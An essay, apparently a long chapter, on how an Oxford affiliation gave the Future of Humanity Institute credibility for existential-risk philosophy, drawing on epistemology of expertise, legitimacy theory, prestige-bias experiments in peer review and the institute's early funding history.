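# Oxford affiliation and the legitimacy of existential risk philosophy

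## Why a warning about human extinction needs a credible source

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-run prospects, especially the ways human history might end early. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy administered it, and its staff came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. In a closing statement, FHI claimed a part in the early growth of several ideas that have since spread well beyond Oxford, including AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), effective altruism (a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort) and longtermism (the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority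 of our time).

The institute's best-known subject was existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom defined the term in a 2002 paper, before the institute existed. A world war with conventional weapons does not qualify, however many people it kills, because humanity could recover from it, but a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify even if everyone lived through it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves rejects defining such a catastrophe simply as extinction, partly because humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does. The definition has to capture the loss of a future that people could otherwise have had.

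Bostrom and colleagues wrote about nuclear war, engineered diseases and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about machines that would greatly exceed the best human minds in almost every field. *The Precipice* (2020), by the institute's Toby Ord, surveys existential risks of all kinds. Bostrom and Ord both ask the public to take seriously an event that has never happened, based on arguments that most readers cannot check.

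### What a listener can check

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down by counting fires, but nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction this way, because humanity is the only known technological civilisation and it still exists. Its survival so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since any people who look back on their past will find that they survived it, even if they did so by luck.

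This is an extreme case of a general problem that the philosopher Alvin Goldman examined in *Experts* (2001). A novice, in Goldman's sense, either has no opinions about a field or doesn't trust them enough to use them in judging people who claim to know it. When two apparent experts contradict each other, the novice has to decide which of them deserves more belief without becoming an expert himself. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence that might help: the two experts' arguments, the number of other experts who side with each, appraisals by third parties (including degrees and posts), signs of interest or bias, and the experts' track records.

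Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. His example is a solar eclipse forecast for Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether it would occur, so Goldman calls the forecast "esoteric" at that time. On the day, anyone in Santa Fe can look up and check, so the same statement becomes "exoteric". An astronomer who keeps getting such forecasts right earns the trust of people who know no astronomy.

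A forecast of extinction cannot earn trust by coming true, because nobody would be left to credit the forecaster. Survivors would also learn little about the forecaster's accuracy if the forecast was a probability rather than a certainty. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 10 per cent and a second puts it at 0.1 per cent. Their probabilities of survival are then 0.9 and 0.999. A listener who started out undecided between them and lived through the century should multiply the odds on the first forecaster by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90. The listener's confidence in that forecaster would fall only from 50 per cent to about 47 per cent.

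Readers can partly judge people who warn about extinction by their nearer predictions, such as what AI systems will be able to do in five or ten years. Anyone can check those when the time comes. A good record shows that the forecaster understands the technology, but it gives much less support to the claim that the technology could cause human extinction, which is usually what people dispute.

Philosophers of existential risk write in fairly plain English, but a novice may still be unable to judge their arguments directly. Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice cannot understand because the vocabulary is technical from those that a novice understands but cannot assess. Much of the argument about superintelligence is of the second kind. A reader can understand the sentence "a very intelligent machine would resist being switched off" without being able to tell whether it is true. Goldman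 does allow that a novice can judge indirectly, by taking it as a sign of superior knowledge when one side in a debate answers every objection and the other does not. This sign can mislead, because practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can give the same impression.

Counting heads runs into a different difficulty. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever the guru believes, and asks what a disciple's agreement is worth. Let *H* be the claim in dispute, *X(H)* the fact that one expert believes it, and *Y(H)* the fact that another does. The two beliefs together should shift a listener's odds on *H* by this factor:

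$$\frac{P(X(H)\mid H)}{P(X(H)\mid \neg H)}\times\frac{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\wedge H)}{P(Y(H)\mid X(H)\wedge \neg H)}$$

The left-hand fraction is the worth of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. If Y is a disciple who agrees with X whether X is right or wrong, both probabilities in the right-hand fraction equal 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y agrees with X only 40 per cent of the time, as long as Y does so equally often when X is right and when X is wrong.

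This bears on FHI because the field was small and many of its members knew one another. The institute's closing statement describes organisations that it inspired and alumni who will continue its work on the same questions in Oxford and elsewhere. Their agreement with Bostrom is evidence only to the extent that they would have disagreed if the reasoning had been bad. Many of them may well have done so. Goldman accepts that a person who hears an expert's reasons, tries new objections and then agrees has supplied new evidence. However, an outsider can seldom tell that person from someone who simply defers to the expert. One remedy is to ask people less closely connected to the institute, whose list of publications includes two surveys of expert opinion about the future of AI, from 2016 and 2018.

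Evidence of bias is easier to find. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors. Checking for bias does not settle much about extinction when both sides have a stake. An institute that depends on grants to study catastrophe has a reason to find it likely, while a company that sells AI has a reason to find it unlikely. Goldman worries more about a bias that runs through an entire field. Its members might habitually overstate their evidence to outsiders to keep their funding, and a novice who consulted a second member would then hear the same overstatement.

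That leaves credentials, such as a university post. Goldman treats degrees, accreditations and posts as a kind of agreement among experts, because people with standing in a field vouch that someone has mastered its methods and basic facts. This evidence is easy for a novice to obtain. But in Goldman's account the vouching has to start somewhere, and it starts best with people whose success outsiders have been able to verify. Outsiders can then reasonably trust those whom these people train and assess. The study of human extinction has no such starting point, whereas in medicine outsiders can see patients recover.

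When someone who warns of extinction holds an Oxford post in philosophy, the post is decent evidence that other philosophers found their reasoning careful. Goldman separates a field's primary questions (will this happen?) from its secondary ones (what evidence and arguments exist, and what do the leading researchers make of them?). A person who knows the secondary questions thoroughly is an expert in a weak sense. Expertise in the strong sense also requires true answers to the primary questions. FHI's researchers had a good claim to expertise in the weak sense, but nobody could verify that they had it in the strong one. A newspaper reader who sees "Oxford professor" has little reason to notice the difference.

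Not every philosopher thinks Goldman's project can succeed even in easier cases. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* grants that novices are badly placed to settle a technical dispute themselves, but denies that assessing the disputants will reliably lead them to a better justified judgement. If that is right, trust in a university's name is a habit that may or may not lead people to the truth, though they will keep relying on it because they have to act on something.

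### Legitimacy, and how it passes from one body to another

Who delivers a warning about extinction therefore matters more than usual. Sociologists of organisations call a good messenger legitimate. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) gave the definition of legitimacy that most later researchers adopted, a general perception or assumption that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some society. A research institute has institutional legitimacy when an audience accepts it as a proper source of claims on its subject, whether or not those claims are true.

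Suchman distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy, and a university research centre can have any of them without the others. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A health ministry that gets usable advice on pandemics from a centre has a reason to support it, whatever the ministry thinks of the centre's philosophy. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of the activity as right. A centre may win it by publishing its methods and declaring its donors, or simply because people think somebody ought to be working on preventing catastrophe. Cognitive legitimacy comes from familiarity. A body with a director, research fellows, a seminar series and technical reports looks like a university research centre, and few people stop to ask why it exists. This last kind was probably the hardest for extinction research to get by itself, because in 2005 the public had no settled idea of what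 an extinction researcher was, although it did have an idea of what an Oxford institute was.

Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, review two decades of work on legitimacy and recommend distinguishing it from reputation and status. Reputation is how favourably people regard an organisation, and status is its rank and honour. Oxford has a great deal of all three, which makes them easy to confuse. A centre can be legitimate while obscure, or lose its legitimacy quickly despite being famous. Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish organisations that people accept without thinking from those that somebody has recently examined and found proper. A long-established food company is both, since shoppers take it for granted while state inspectors check it. FHI's outside admirers tended to accept it without examining it, as shoppers do.

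Deephouse and colleagues also review research on how legitimacy spills over from one organisation to another. When people have to judge an unfamiliar body, they often rely on their feelings about its better-known partners. The original case was the United Nations Global Compact, a corporate responsibility scheme whose standing with the general public depended on how people felt about the organisations affiliated with it. This would explain why a reader who had never heard of FHI might trust it immediately. Relying on a well-known name can also protect people from blame. The review quotes the old office saying that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM, and an editor who quotes an Oxford professor on human extinction has similar protection.

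An organisation cannot award itself this standing. The paper *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* describes legitimacy as a judgement made by an organisation's constituents, and warns that organisations that pursue it too eagerly can seem manipulative. A centre that mentioned its university at every opportunity would run that risk.

### What "Oxford" can mean

An affiliation is a formal tie between a researcher or centre and a university, visible in job titles, addresses and press descriptions. But saying that Oxford backed FHI can mean quite different things.

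An Oxford affiliation can mean that the university employed the institute's staff and gave them a contract, an office and an address. Anders Sandberg, one of the institute's researchers, has a background in computer science and neuroscience, but the Foresight Institute's profile *Anders Sandberg* has the heading "Philosophy". The profile lists membership of the Faculty of Philosophy since 2006, along with posts at the Oxford Martin School, a research and policy unit of the university, and at an Oxford centre for practical ethics. These details are accurate, but they don't show what Oxford's philosophers thought of Sandberg's work.

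The clearest sign of the Faculty of Philosophy's view of the Future of Humanity Institute is how it used its control over hiring. By the institute's account, the Faculty froze the institute's fundraising and recruitment from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. That account comes from the losing side, and the freeze may reflect administrative friction more than any view of the research. Still, it shows that a group can keep its Oxford affiliation for years after its department has stopped wanting it to grow.

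"Oxford" can also mean the name's reputation among people who have never met an Oxford philosopher. That reputation did not come from FHI or depend on the Faculty's opinion of the institute. The different meanings of "Oxford" overlap in the university's online repository entry for the Future of Humanity Institute (2024) final report, deposited four days before the institute closed. The entry lists the report's author under the Philosophy Faculty, names the institute itself as publisher, and gives the review status as "Reviewed (other)". A casual visitor sees an Oxford report, but a philosopher on a hiring committee would see a text that had not gone through a journal.

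### Audiences and questions

Academics, the public and policymakers want different things from a source. Academics look for work in the forms their discipline rewards, usually peer-reviewed papers. Journalists and their readers want a person with a short title who can explain the danger clearly. Reporters know this can cause trouble. A paper on trust from the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, has a chapter on conflict between experts and cases where deferring to consensus fails. Policymakers need advice they can use and later defend to colleagues.

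Standing with one of these audiences does not guarantee standing with the others, but it can lead to it. Deephouse and colleagues note that the press reports what regulators decide and also shapes what the public thinks. A politician may invite a philosopher to give evidence because of a newspaper profile, and the next profile may mention the evidence. By then it is hard to tell how much of the attention began with the university.

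For any episode in the institute's history, it helps to ask who granted the standing (the Faculty, an editor, a parliamentary committee or a donor), what it brought (money, staff, a hearing, or a change in what people believed or did), and what else could explain the result. Bostrom's papers on existential risk and on the possibility that we live in a computer simulation both appeared before FHI opened, so the institute's name cannot explain their early reception. Good writing, rich donors, famous admirers and progress in AI are all alternative explanations for what came later.

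The surviving evidence also needs to be read with care, because much of it comes from people who were fond of the institute. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls the report an epitaph and concedes that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, writes as an outsider but with evident affection, and ranks it among the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world. These writers are well placed to describe what happened inside the institute, but they can only guess whether a minister or an editor would have listened to the same people without the Oxford affiliation.

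## Experiments on famous names and credibility

Experimenters can test how much a famous name affects credibility by showing different people the same text under different names. If only the fame of the author or institution changes, the difference in their judgements is the prestige effect. This is a small-scale substitute for rerunning the institute's history without Oxford, which nobody can do. Most measurements of the effect come from peer review, in which other researchers advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper.

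### Obscure names and invented institutions

The most famous study, published by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci in 1982, is also one of the hardest to interpret. They resubmitted twelve published articles to the journals that had printed them, with the consent of the original authors, who worked in prestigious American psychology departments. Peters and Ceci replaced the authors' names with false ones and their universities with made-up places such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) reports that three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the trick, so nine articles went through full review. The journals rejected eight of the nine, often citing serious flaws of method.

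It is tempting to conclude that the obscure addresses sank the articles. However, Peters and Ceci did not also resubmit articles under famous names, so there is nothing to compare the eight rejections with. These journals rejected about 80 per cent of what they received. If each of the nine articles had faced an 80 per cent chance of rejection whoever its author was, the probability of at least eight rejections would have been

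$$9(0.8)^8(0.2)+(0.8)^9\approx 0.44.$$

So a nearly random review process could easily have given the same result without any prejudice against unknown authors. The articles had already passed review once and were presumably better than the average submission, so the rejections are somewhat more surprising than this figure suggests. But peer review does involve a good deal of chance. Tomkins and colleagues cite an experiment at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, which sent some papers through two parallel reviews. Its results implied that a second round of selection would have accepted only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers accepted in the first.

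Reviewers may also react to things other than the name. *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* (Armstrong, 1982), a commentary on Peters and Ceci, offered a tongue-in-cheek "author's formula" for getting published, based on a review of research about journals. Under the formula, authors should avoid important problems, leave existing beliefs unchallenged, obtain no surprising results and write unclearly. Work on human extinction breaks most of these rules, so if Armstrong was right, researchers in that field needed the help of a good name more than most.

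### What a top university is worth to a paper

Tomkins and colleagues ran a much better-controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Of the 500 papers that remained at the end, a few had only three reviews.

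Seeing authors' names changed which papers reviewers favoured, although single-blind and double-blind reviewers gave similar average scores. Tomkins and colleagues used the double-blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then tested what else predicted a favourable score from a single-blind reviewer. Having an author at one of the world's top 50 universities for computer science multiplied the odds of a favourable score by 1.58. Having a famous author multiplied them by 1.63, and having an author at Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10.

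An odds multiplier of 1.58 does not mean that a paper's chances rise by 58 per cent. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so to turn odds *o* back into a probability one calculates *o*/(1 + *o*). In the fitted model, a paper of average quality with no special advantages has odds of 0.16 of a favourable score from a single-blind reviewer:

$$\frac{0.16}{1+0.16}\approx 13.8\%$$

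A top university raises the odds to 0.16 × 1.58, or about 0.253:

$$\frac{0.253}{1+0.253}\approx 20.2\%$$

The name therefore adds about six favourable reviews per hundred. The estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier of about 1.09 to 2.29, so the probability of a favourable review with the name attached could be anywhere from 15 to 27 per cent. The gain is much larger for borderline papers than for those nearly every reviewer would reject. The same multiplier raises an even chance to 61 per cent, but a 1 per cent chance only to 1.6 per cent.

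The estimate of 1.58 may be too high. Reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to read, and the single-blind reviewers, who could see the names, bid for fewer papers and favoured those from top universities. The two groups of reviewers may therefore have differed in more than whether they could see the names. The double-blind scores used to measure quality are also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.38 between two reviewers of the same paper. If top universities do submit better papers, these scores will capture only part of the difference, and some of the rest will appear in the statistical model as an effect of the university's name. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites published concerns about the experiment's design and methods. Tomkins and colleagues note that the estimate could also be too low, because even the single-blind reviewers read PDFs without names on them,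 which may have weakened the effect.

Other trials disagree on who benefits. In the late 1980s, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review* to single-blind or double-blind review. Tomkins and colleagues report that authors at middling institutions did better when reviewers could see who they were, while those at the very top and bottom institutions did about equally well either way. At a medical conference, by contrast, single-blind review favoured authors from prestigious institutions in the United States and other English-speaking countries, according to *The present and future of peer review*. Controlled trials of this kind are rare, mostly because journals forbid authors to submit the same paper twice, and *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* warns that they can reach incompatible conclusions.

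*The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* describes an experiment in which readers rated research abstracts that the experimenters had attributed to either rich or poor countries. On a scale of 0 to 100, the rich-country label raised the perceived strength of the evidence by 1.35 points, a difference that could easily be chance, and perceived relevance by 4.50 points. Both effects are small. If the pattern held for existential risk, affiliation with a famous university might make a warning seem more relevant to readers without making them more confident that it was true.

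### A Nobel laureate and a novice

The largest effect comes from *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022), which used a real finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher. Smith had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar and Inoua had 42. The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and the rest saw neither.

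Huber and colleagues based their main comparison on the 313 reviewers whose invitations did not name an author. These reviewers agreed to read the paper before they learned who wrote it, if they learned at all.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |

Compared with showing no name, showing Smith's name multiplied the odds that a reviewer would recommend something other than rejection by about 3.2, and showing Inoua's name roughly halved them. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also rated the paper's details more highly, including whether the data supported the conclusions, although the data were the same in every version.

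This experiment covered one paper, in one journal, with one pair of authors. A Nobel prize gives an economist about as much prestige as possible, so an ordinary professorship must have a smaller effect. Names also suggest things other than fame, such as a person's origins. Smith and Inoua both worked at Chapman University in California, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of a university's name.

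The study also found that, of the researchers who replied to an invitation to review the paper, 38.5 per cent accepted when the invitation named Smith, against 28.5 per cent when it named the little-known Inoua. Those who accepted knowing the paper was Inoua's then judged it more mildly than reviewers whose invitation had named no author. An unknown author may therefore have fewer but more sympathetic readers. Something similar could happen to an unaffiliated writer on human extinction, whose few readers might be mostly people who already take the subject seriously. Their favourable reactions would be a poor guide to how everyone else would react.

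Smith's reviewers weren't obviously making a mistake. Reviewers often misjudge papers, and a long record of good work in economics is some evidence that the next economics paper will be good too. The problem arises if someone later treats the published paper as independent support for its author. A journalist who trusts a professor because of the university, and trusts the professor's paper because it passed peer review, may be counting the university's reputation twice. This is a version of the problem with Goldman's guru and disciples, since the reviewers' approval partly depends on the reputation it appears to confirm.

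### Nonsense from scientists and gurus

In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022) showed 10,195 people in 24 countries obscure, meaningless statements credited to either a scientist or a spiritual guru. Unlike reviewers of a paper, the participants had no argument to check. In all 24 countries, people found the statements more credible when they came from the scientist, though this preference was weaker among more religious participants.

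Suzanne Hoogeveen called this finding "hopefully reassuring" in the University of Amsterdam's *Scientists carry greater credibility than spiritual gurus* (2022), given how much people talk about scepticism over vaccines and climate change. It is reassuring if scientists usually know what they are talking about, but less so in a subject where listeners cannot tell a good argument from a bad one, because they will rely heavily on the speaker's label whether or not the speaker deserves it.

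The design can't isolate the effect of prestige, because a scientist and a guru differ in many other ways. There was also no version without a named source, so nobody can tell how much credibility the scientist's name added and how much the guru's removed. Finally, believing a vague sentence in a survey requires nothing of participants, unlike believing a warning that calls for new laws or large sums of money.

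Even so, the contrast may fit the early years of existential risk research better than the peer review experiments do. Conference reviewers compare scientists with other scientists. A member of the public who came across a man predicting superintelligent machines in 2005 might have wondered whether he was a guru. For many people, a post at Oxford would have ruled that out. If so, the affiliation mattered more as a sign that the speaker was an academic than as a sign of Oxford's rank, and a much less famous university might have done nearly as well.

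### The price of warning people

An affiliation might also affect whether anyone gives a warning. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies, with 5,342 participants, on why people keep quiet about unlikely disasters. In one, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts who saw a 5 per cent chance of a terrible new virus within three years. They could urge society to spend $10 billion on a vaccine, money that would be wasted if the virus never came. Participants who would have to give the warning publicly were more worried about blame and less willing to give it, rating their willingness at 4.56 out of 7, compared with 5.25 for those who could stay anonymous.

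Caviola and colleagues found the same kind of fear in people who might have to give real warnings. They asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences about two AI risks that were equally important to prepare for, one severe but unlikely and the other milder but likelier. The researchers worried more about being criticized for raising the severe one. People were most reluctant to warn when they were the only one doing so and when there was no objective evidence for the risk. Someone who warned about superintelligence in 2005 came close to meeting both conditions.

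A research institute could plausibly make it easier to give a warning, because its staff have colleagues who give the same warning and warning people is part of their job. Caviola and colleagues did not test this. Their participants only imagined the situation, and in the virus study the experimenters promised everyone that decision-makers would take the warning seriously, which an unknown person cannot count on.

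Listeners can find a statement about a disaster less credible simply because it gives a low probability. In *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked 389 American policymakers to imagine reading a United Nations report on climate change and to rate two statements from it. One gave a 5 per cent chance of warming by 6.3°F or more, and the other gave a 95 per cent chance of warming by 3.8°F or more. Both could come from the same forecast and evidence, but the policymakers found the 5 per cent statement less credible, by 0.28 standard deviations. (Other versions reversed the wording to "or less", so the size of the temperature rise doesn't explain the result.) The gap was 0.26 among 308 judges and lawyers, and 0.59 among 201 doctors who considered a consultant's estimate of the benefits of exercise for hospital patients.

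The participants saw the high and low probabilities side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast. More importantly, Neto and colleagues never changed the source. Their climate study shows that a low probability can reduce the credibility of a claim from a body as prominent as the United Nations, but not whether an obscure body would have lost more credibility. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre where Caviola worked, lists a 2025 paper by the same three researchers, *Communicating Tail-Risk Credibly*.

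The two lines of research suggest a trade-off for a forecaster who honestly reports a 5 per cent chance of extinction. Giving the number may make the warning less credible now. But Caviola and colleagues also found that when a disaster failed to happen, people blamed the warner less and trusted the warner more if the original warning had made clear that the disaster was unlikely.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

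Few experiments have varied who gives a warning about AI, and those closest to the question of extinction also varied the warning itself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four texts. Three were by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author; Bill Joy, who wrote an influential warning about technology in general; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who describes a vivid scenario for the near future. The fourth, a *WIRED* article that avoided the subject of existential risk, served as the baseline. If Russell's readers became more worried than Aschenbrenner's, the design could not show whether Russell's standing or his arguments made the difference.

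An online experiment on the environmental effects of AI varied the message and the messenger separately. Participants read positive or negative messages about those effects from either a scientist or a journalist. The negative messages increased support for regulation, but the messenger made very little difference, so the large effects found in peer review may not apply everywhere. The messenger may have mattered little here because the topic is familiar, and readers don't need to trust a scientist to believe that data centres use electricity.

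Telling people that experts are worried does not seem to work well either. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* compared a range of arguments by how far each moved readers' estimates of the danger. The argument from expert opinion did worst, which suggests that authority is a weak substitute for an argument. The result leaves open whether an Oxford philosopher would persuade more people than an unknown writer with the same argument, because hearing an argument from an expert is different from hearing that experts agree with it.

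*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey taken before and after a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, neither of whom is a university academic. Among 89 attendees who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of the self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Newcomers might also respond more to a venue's prestige, since they have less to go on than experts, but this survey cannot show that because the attendees chose to come and nobody ran the same event in a less famous place.

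Polls give some idea of whom people would like to hear from, though they can't replace an experiment. In a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for caution with advanced AI, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included AI researchers at universities, international bodies and AI researchers at non-profits. One in five adults trusted nobody. The poll's category of university AI researchers combines a university affiliation with a technical background, and a philosopher at Oxford has only the affiliation.

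The main obstacle to applying the peer review results to Bostrom or Ord is that the studies tested prestige in the same field as the work under review, or a closely related one. Smith's prize was for economics, and his reviewers were judging a finance paper. The top universities at WSDM were top universities for computer science. Nobody has measured how much of a philosopher's prestige carries over when the philosopher talks about machines, or whether an Oxford affiliation alone can make up for expertise in a different field. The effect probably runs in the same direction, since visible prestige helped authors in most of these studies, but it could be anywhere from negligible to large.

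Even a modest effect could have mattered over twenty years. *The present and future of peer review* notes that small biases can add up to large disparities over a series of decisions by many people. Suppose a warning has to get past a funder, an editor and a parliamentary committee, and a prestigious affiliation raises its chance at each stage from 13.8 to 20.2 per cent, as in the worked example. Its chance of getting past all three rises from about 0.26 to 0.82 per cent, roughly a threefold increase. This calculation assumes that the three decide independently. If each instead treats the previous decision as a recommendation, the first success matters more, and so does anything that helped to secure it.

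In the missing experiment, researchers would credit the same page of argument about extinction from AI to an Oxford philosopher, a philosopher at a little-known university, an AI engineer or an unaffiliated writer, or leave it unsigned. They would then ask readers how likely they think extinction is and what they would want a government to do. With about 400 readers for each version, comparing any two versions would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation.

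## How existential risk research got an Oxford address, 2005 to 2013

In the 1990s, much of the discussion of superintelligent machines took place on the mailing lists of transhumanists, who want to use technology to radically improve human bodies, minds and lifespans. Nick Bostrom, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky all belonged to one such community, the Extropians. Yudkowsky, an American who had quit high school to teach himself, later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to get away from the Extropians' libertarian politics.

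Bostrom was also pursuing an ordinary academic career. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in philosophy from the London School of Economics, a lectureship at Yale, and a British Academy postdoctoral fellowship in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy from 2003 to 2005. By the end of 2003 he had published in *Mind*, the *Journal of Philosophy* and the *Philosophical Quarterly*, mostly on what observers can infer from their own existence. His 2002 paper defining existential risk appeared in an electronic journal, the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. His standing among philosophers therefore rested mainly on his work on puzzles about probability, and the fellowship is weak evidence of what they thought about research on extinction.

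### James Martin's money

In June 2005 James Martin, an Oxford graduate who had grown rich in information technology, endowed a new school at the university for research on the problems of the coming century. His 1977 book *The Wired Society* had anticipated the internet. The Independent's *Computer pioneer gives Oxford £60m to solve the world's biggest problems* put the endowment at £60 million, enough to yield about £3 million a year, and *Oxford tackles the future* (Guinnessy, 2005) gave the same total. Later accounts give a higher total; *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) says the gift exceeded £70 million and was the largest the university had ever received.

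The early reports mentioned climate change, ageing populations and epidemics, but not superintelligence. But Martin was already receptive, and he told the press about risks that "could threaten the future of humanity itself". He also thought university researchers had become too specialised, which helped an applicant whose subject had no department.

Bostrom heard about the planned gift from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made a case to the university's fundraising office. According to institute lore, Oxford then seated Bostrom next to Martin at a donor dinner, and Martin was captivated. Ough treats this story with caution. Martin died in 2013. Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when and says there was no single turning point.

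Whatever happened at dinner, a donor and a fundraising office gave the new subject its start, rather than a panel of philosophers comparing research proposals. The Oxford fellowship mattered because it gave Bostrom access to both. Someone with the same ideas at another university would have had no claim on money that Martin was giving to Oxford. But Bostrom and Martin had met before the gift, and Bostrom appeared in a documentary that Martin produced in 2006, so they might have found another way to work together.

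The institute's small share paid for a few people for three years, and the Oxford Martin School (as the new school came to be called) then extended it. Sandberg puts the total at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, which is about £190,000 a year and less than 2 per cent of a £70 million gift. A further £1.2 million funded a programme on the effects of future technology from 2012 to 2014. The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018), announcing a later grant, says that the School's own funding lasted until 2015.

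For the whole period from 2005 to 2016, Sandberg gives this split:

| Source | Share of funding |
|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | 60% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 20% |
| Private donors | 20% |

None of these sources was a research council or similar body that asks specialists to rank competing proposals. The list seems incomplete, though, because it has no entry for the European Union, which Sandberg says funded the institute's first major project. Amlin gave its £900,000 after Bostrom advised the company in 2010. The money paid for research on whether insurers were creating a shared danger by all relying on the same imperfect catastrophe models. Sandberg calls the work useful but "not a natural fit" for the institute, which later handed it over to other researchers.

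### Fitting in

The institute started out in Littlegate House in central Oxford, where it shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, which had opened in 2003. Heather Bradshaw-Martin of the Uehiro Centre helped to get the institute going. The institute thus had a neighbour whose subject other academics already recognised. In Sandberg's account of the arrangement, both groups agreed that practical ethics could extend beyond medical ethics to global policy and the interests of future generations.

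Philosophers from outside the institute also helped decide whom it hired. Sandberg was interviewed in July 2005 in the Faculty's Ryle Room, named after the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Sandberg explained some neuroscience to the panel, mentioned a talent for web design and got the job. The institute soon hired others whose specialisms a philosophy panel could assess. According to the online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, it took on Rebecca Roache to work on the ethics of enhancement, Rafaela Hillerbrand on decisions under risk and Nicholas Shackel on theoretical ethics.

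Sandberg describes the panels mainly as a constraint, because candidates had to produce work that outsiders could understand. But the panels also gave the institute outside approval, which it could not have given itself. In Goldman's terms, approval from a panel member with no stake in the institute is better evidence than approval from a colleague who already shares the candidate's views. However, the panels were judging whether candidates could do good research, and did not have to decide whether AI might kill everyone.

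The first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. The institute and the Uehiro Centre handled the part on cognitive enhancement, the use of drugs or other technology to make people think better. Sandberg says they aimed to produce the required "deliverables" while protecting some time for the questions they cared about most.

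Enhancement suited this purpose because it was an established topic in bioethics to which philosophers could contribute without accepting any forecast about machines. In 2006 Bostrom and Toby Ord introduced the "reversal test" in a paper in the journal *Ethics*. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise people's intelligence, the test is to ask whether it would be good to lower it. A person who thinks both changes would be bad is in effect claiming that the present level is best, and should be able to say why. A person who can't may simply be attached to the way things are. Opponents of enhancement can often give a reason, such as the danger of disturbing an evolved balance, but the test at least requires them to state it.

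The institute published a lot for its size. By its own count, it produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, with another 32 in preparation, as well as 43 other articles and book chapters, five books, and 20 reprints and translations. That is nearly two journal papers a month, at a time when it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, though unsalaried associates may account for some of the papers.

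A total like this helps in a university that counts publications, but it is a poor measure of quality. It counted pieces in *Ethics* and *Nature* the same as pieces in much slighter outlets. For 2007, Bostrom lists two pieces with the same title in two philosophy journals, one three pages long and the other two. Not all the output was about the future of humanity, either. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* includes a volume of essays on Wittgenstein, co-edited by one of the institute's philosophers and published in August 2007.

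### What it cost

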